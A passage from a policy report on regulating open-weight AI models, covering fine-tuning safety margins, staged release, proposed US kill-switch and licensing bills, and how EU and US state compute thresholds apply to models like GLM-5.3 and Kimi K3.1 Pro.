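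Because buyers can train open weights further, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* and others want a larger margin of safety for them than for closed models. The training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 gives an idea of how large, since it added 30 points on ExploitBench in two months. Suppose a regulator decides that 50 points is dangerous and wants a margin that covers a gain of that size. An open model could then be published only if

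measured score + 30 < 50

that is, if it scored below 20. GLM-5.2, at 24.4, and Kimi K3, at 32.2, would both have failed, although neither looked especially dangerous when it came out. A margin of ten points would have let GLM-5.2 through. Few outsiders could repeat what Z.ai did, so 30 points is probably too cautious for ordinary criminals. It is not too cautious for a rival company or a state.

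Staged release avoids some of this guesswork, because defenders get the model first and everyone learns something before the last, irreversible step. Its main weakness is that a stage is only useful if it lasts long enough to fix what the defenders find, and if a bad discovery can stop the release. Z.ai's stage lasted 11 days, and the company had announced the release date in advance, so a bad discovery might not have stopped the release.

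The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill from the summer of 2026, shows how awkwardly open weights fit into general AI safety law. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers on demand, with fines of around $20 million a day. Nobody can do that to downloaded weights, so the bill covers only hosted models. This exemption is understandable, but it leaves the fewest requirements on the models that are hardest to stop. Thezvi supports the bill but points out that its coverage depends on a model's past revenue, so a new model would be exempt on its first day.

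The FRONTIER Act would turn state rules on safety plans and incident reports into federal law, add an emergency power to shut models down, and permanently override the states. Its full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and spending on AI. Some supporters of open models immediately objected that a regulator could later lower those thresholds. Thezvi, who had not yet read the whole bill, replied that no law can both guarantee everyone's right to publish any model and protect against catastrophic misuse. He is right, but a critic can still reasonably ask for the thresholds to be written into the law, where only Congress can change them.

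### How current law treats open models

Neither European law nor American state law exempts powerful models just because their weights are public, but the thresholds exclude most open models in practice. The European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the documentation it requires for other general-purpose models. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the voluntary code that accompanies the law acknowledges that developers can't monitor open weights after release, and calls for them to concentrate on safeguards and warnings beforehand.

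California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan and say how they follow it. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These laws require openness about risks but don't ban publishing weights.

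At six operations per active weight per token, the two leading open models would reach the thresholds after training on this much text:

| Model | Active weights | European threshold (10²⁵) | Californian threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 42 trillion tokens | 420 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 104 billion | 16 trillion tokens | 160 trillion tokens |

Developers of large open models have mostly reported training on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens. Z.ai reported 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, the first model in the series. Based on these figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above the European threshold and GLM-5.3 may be below it, although GLM-5.3 was the best open model at hacking when CAISI tested it in September. Both are probably far below the Californian threshold. The kind of practice that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 also counts towards the totals, but Z.ai hasn't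 said how much computing that took.

The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities, so it could still classify GLM-5.3 as one. It could fine Z.ai or order the model off the European market, but copies that Europeans had already downloaded would keep working.
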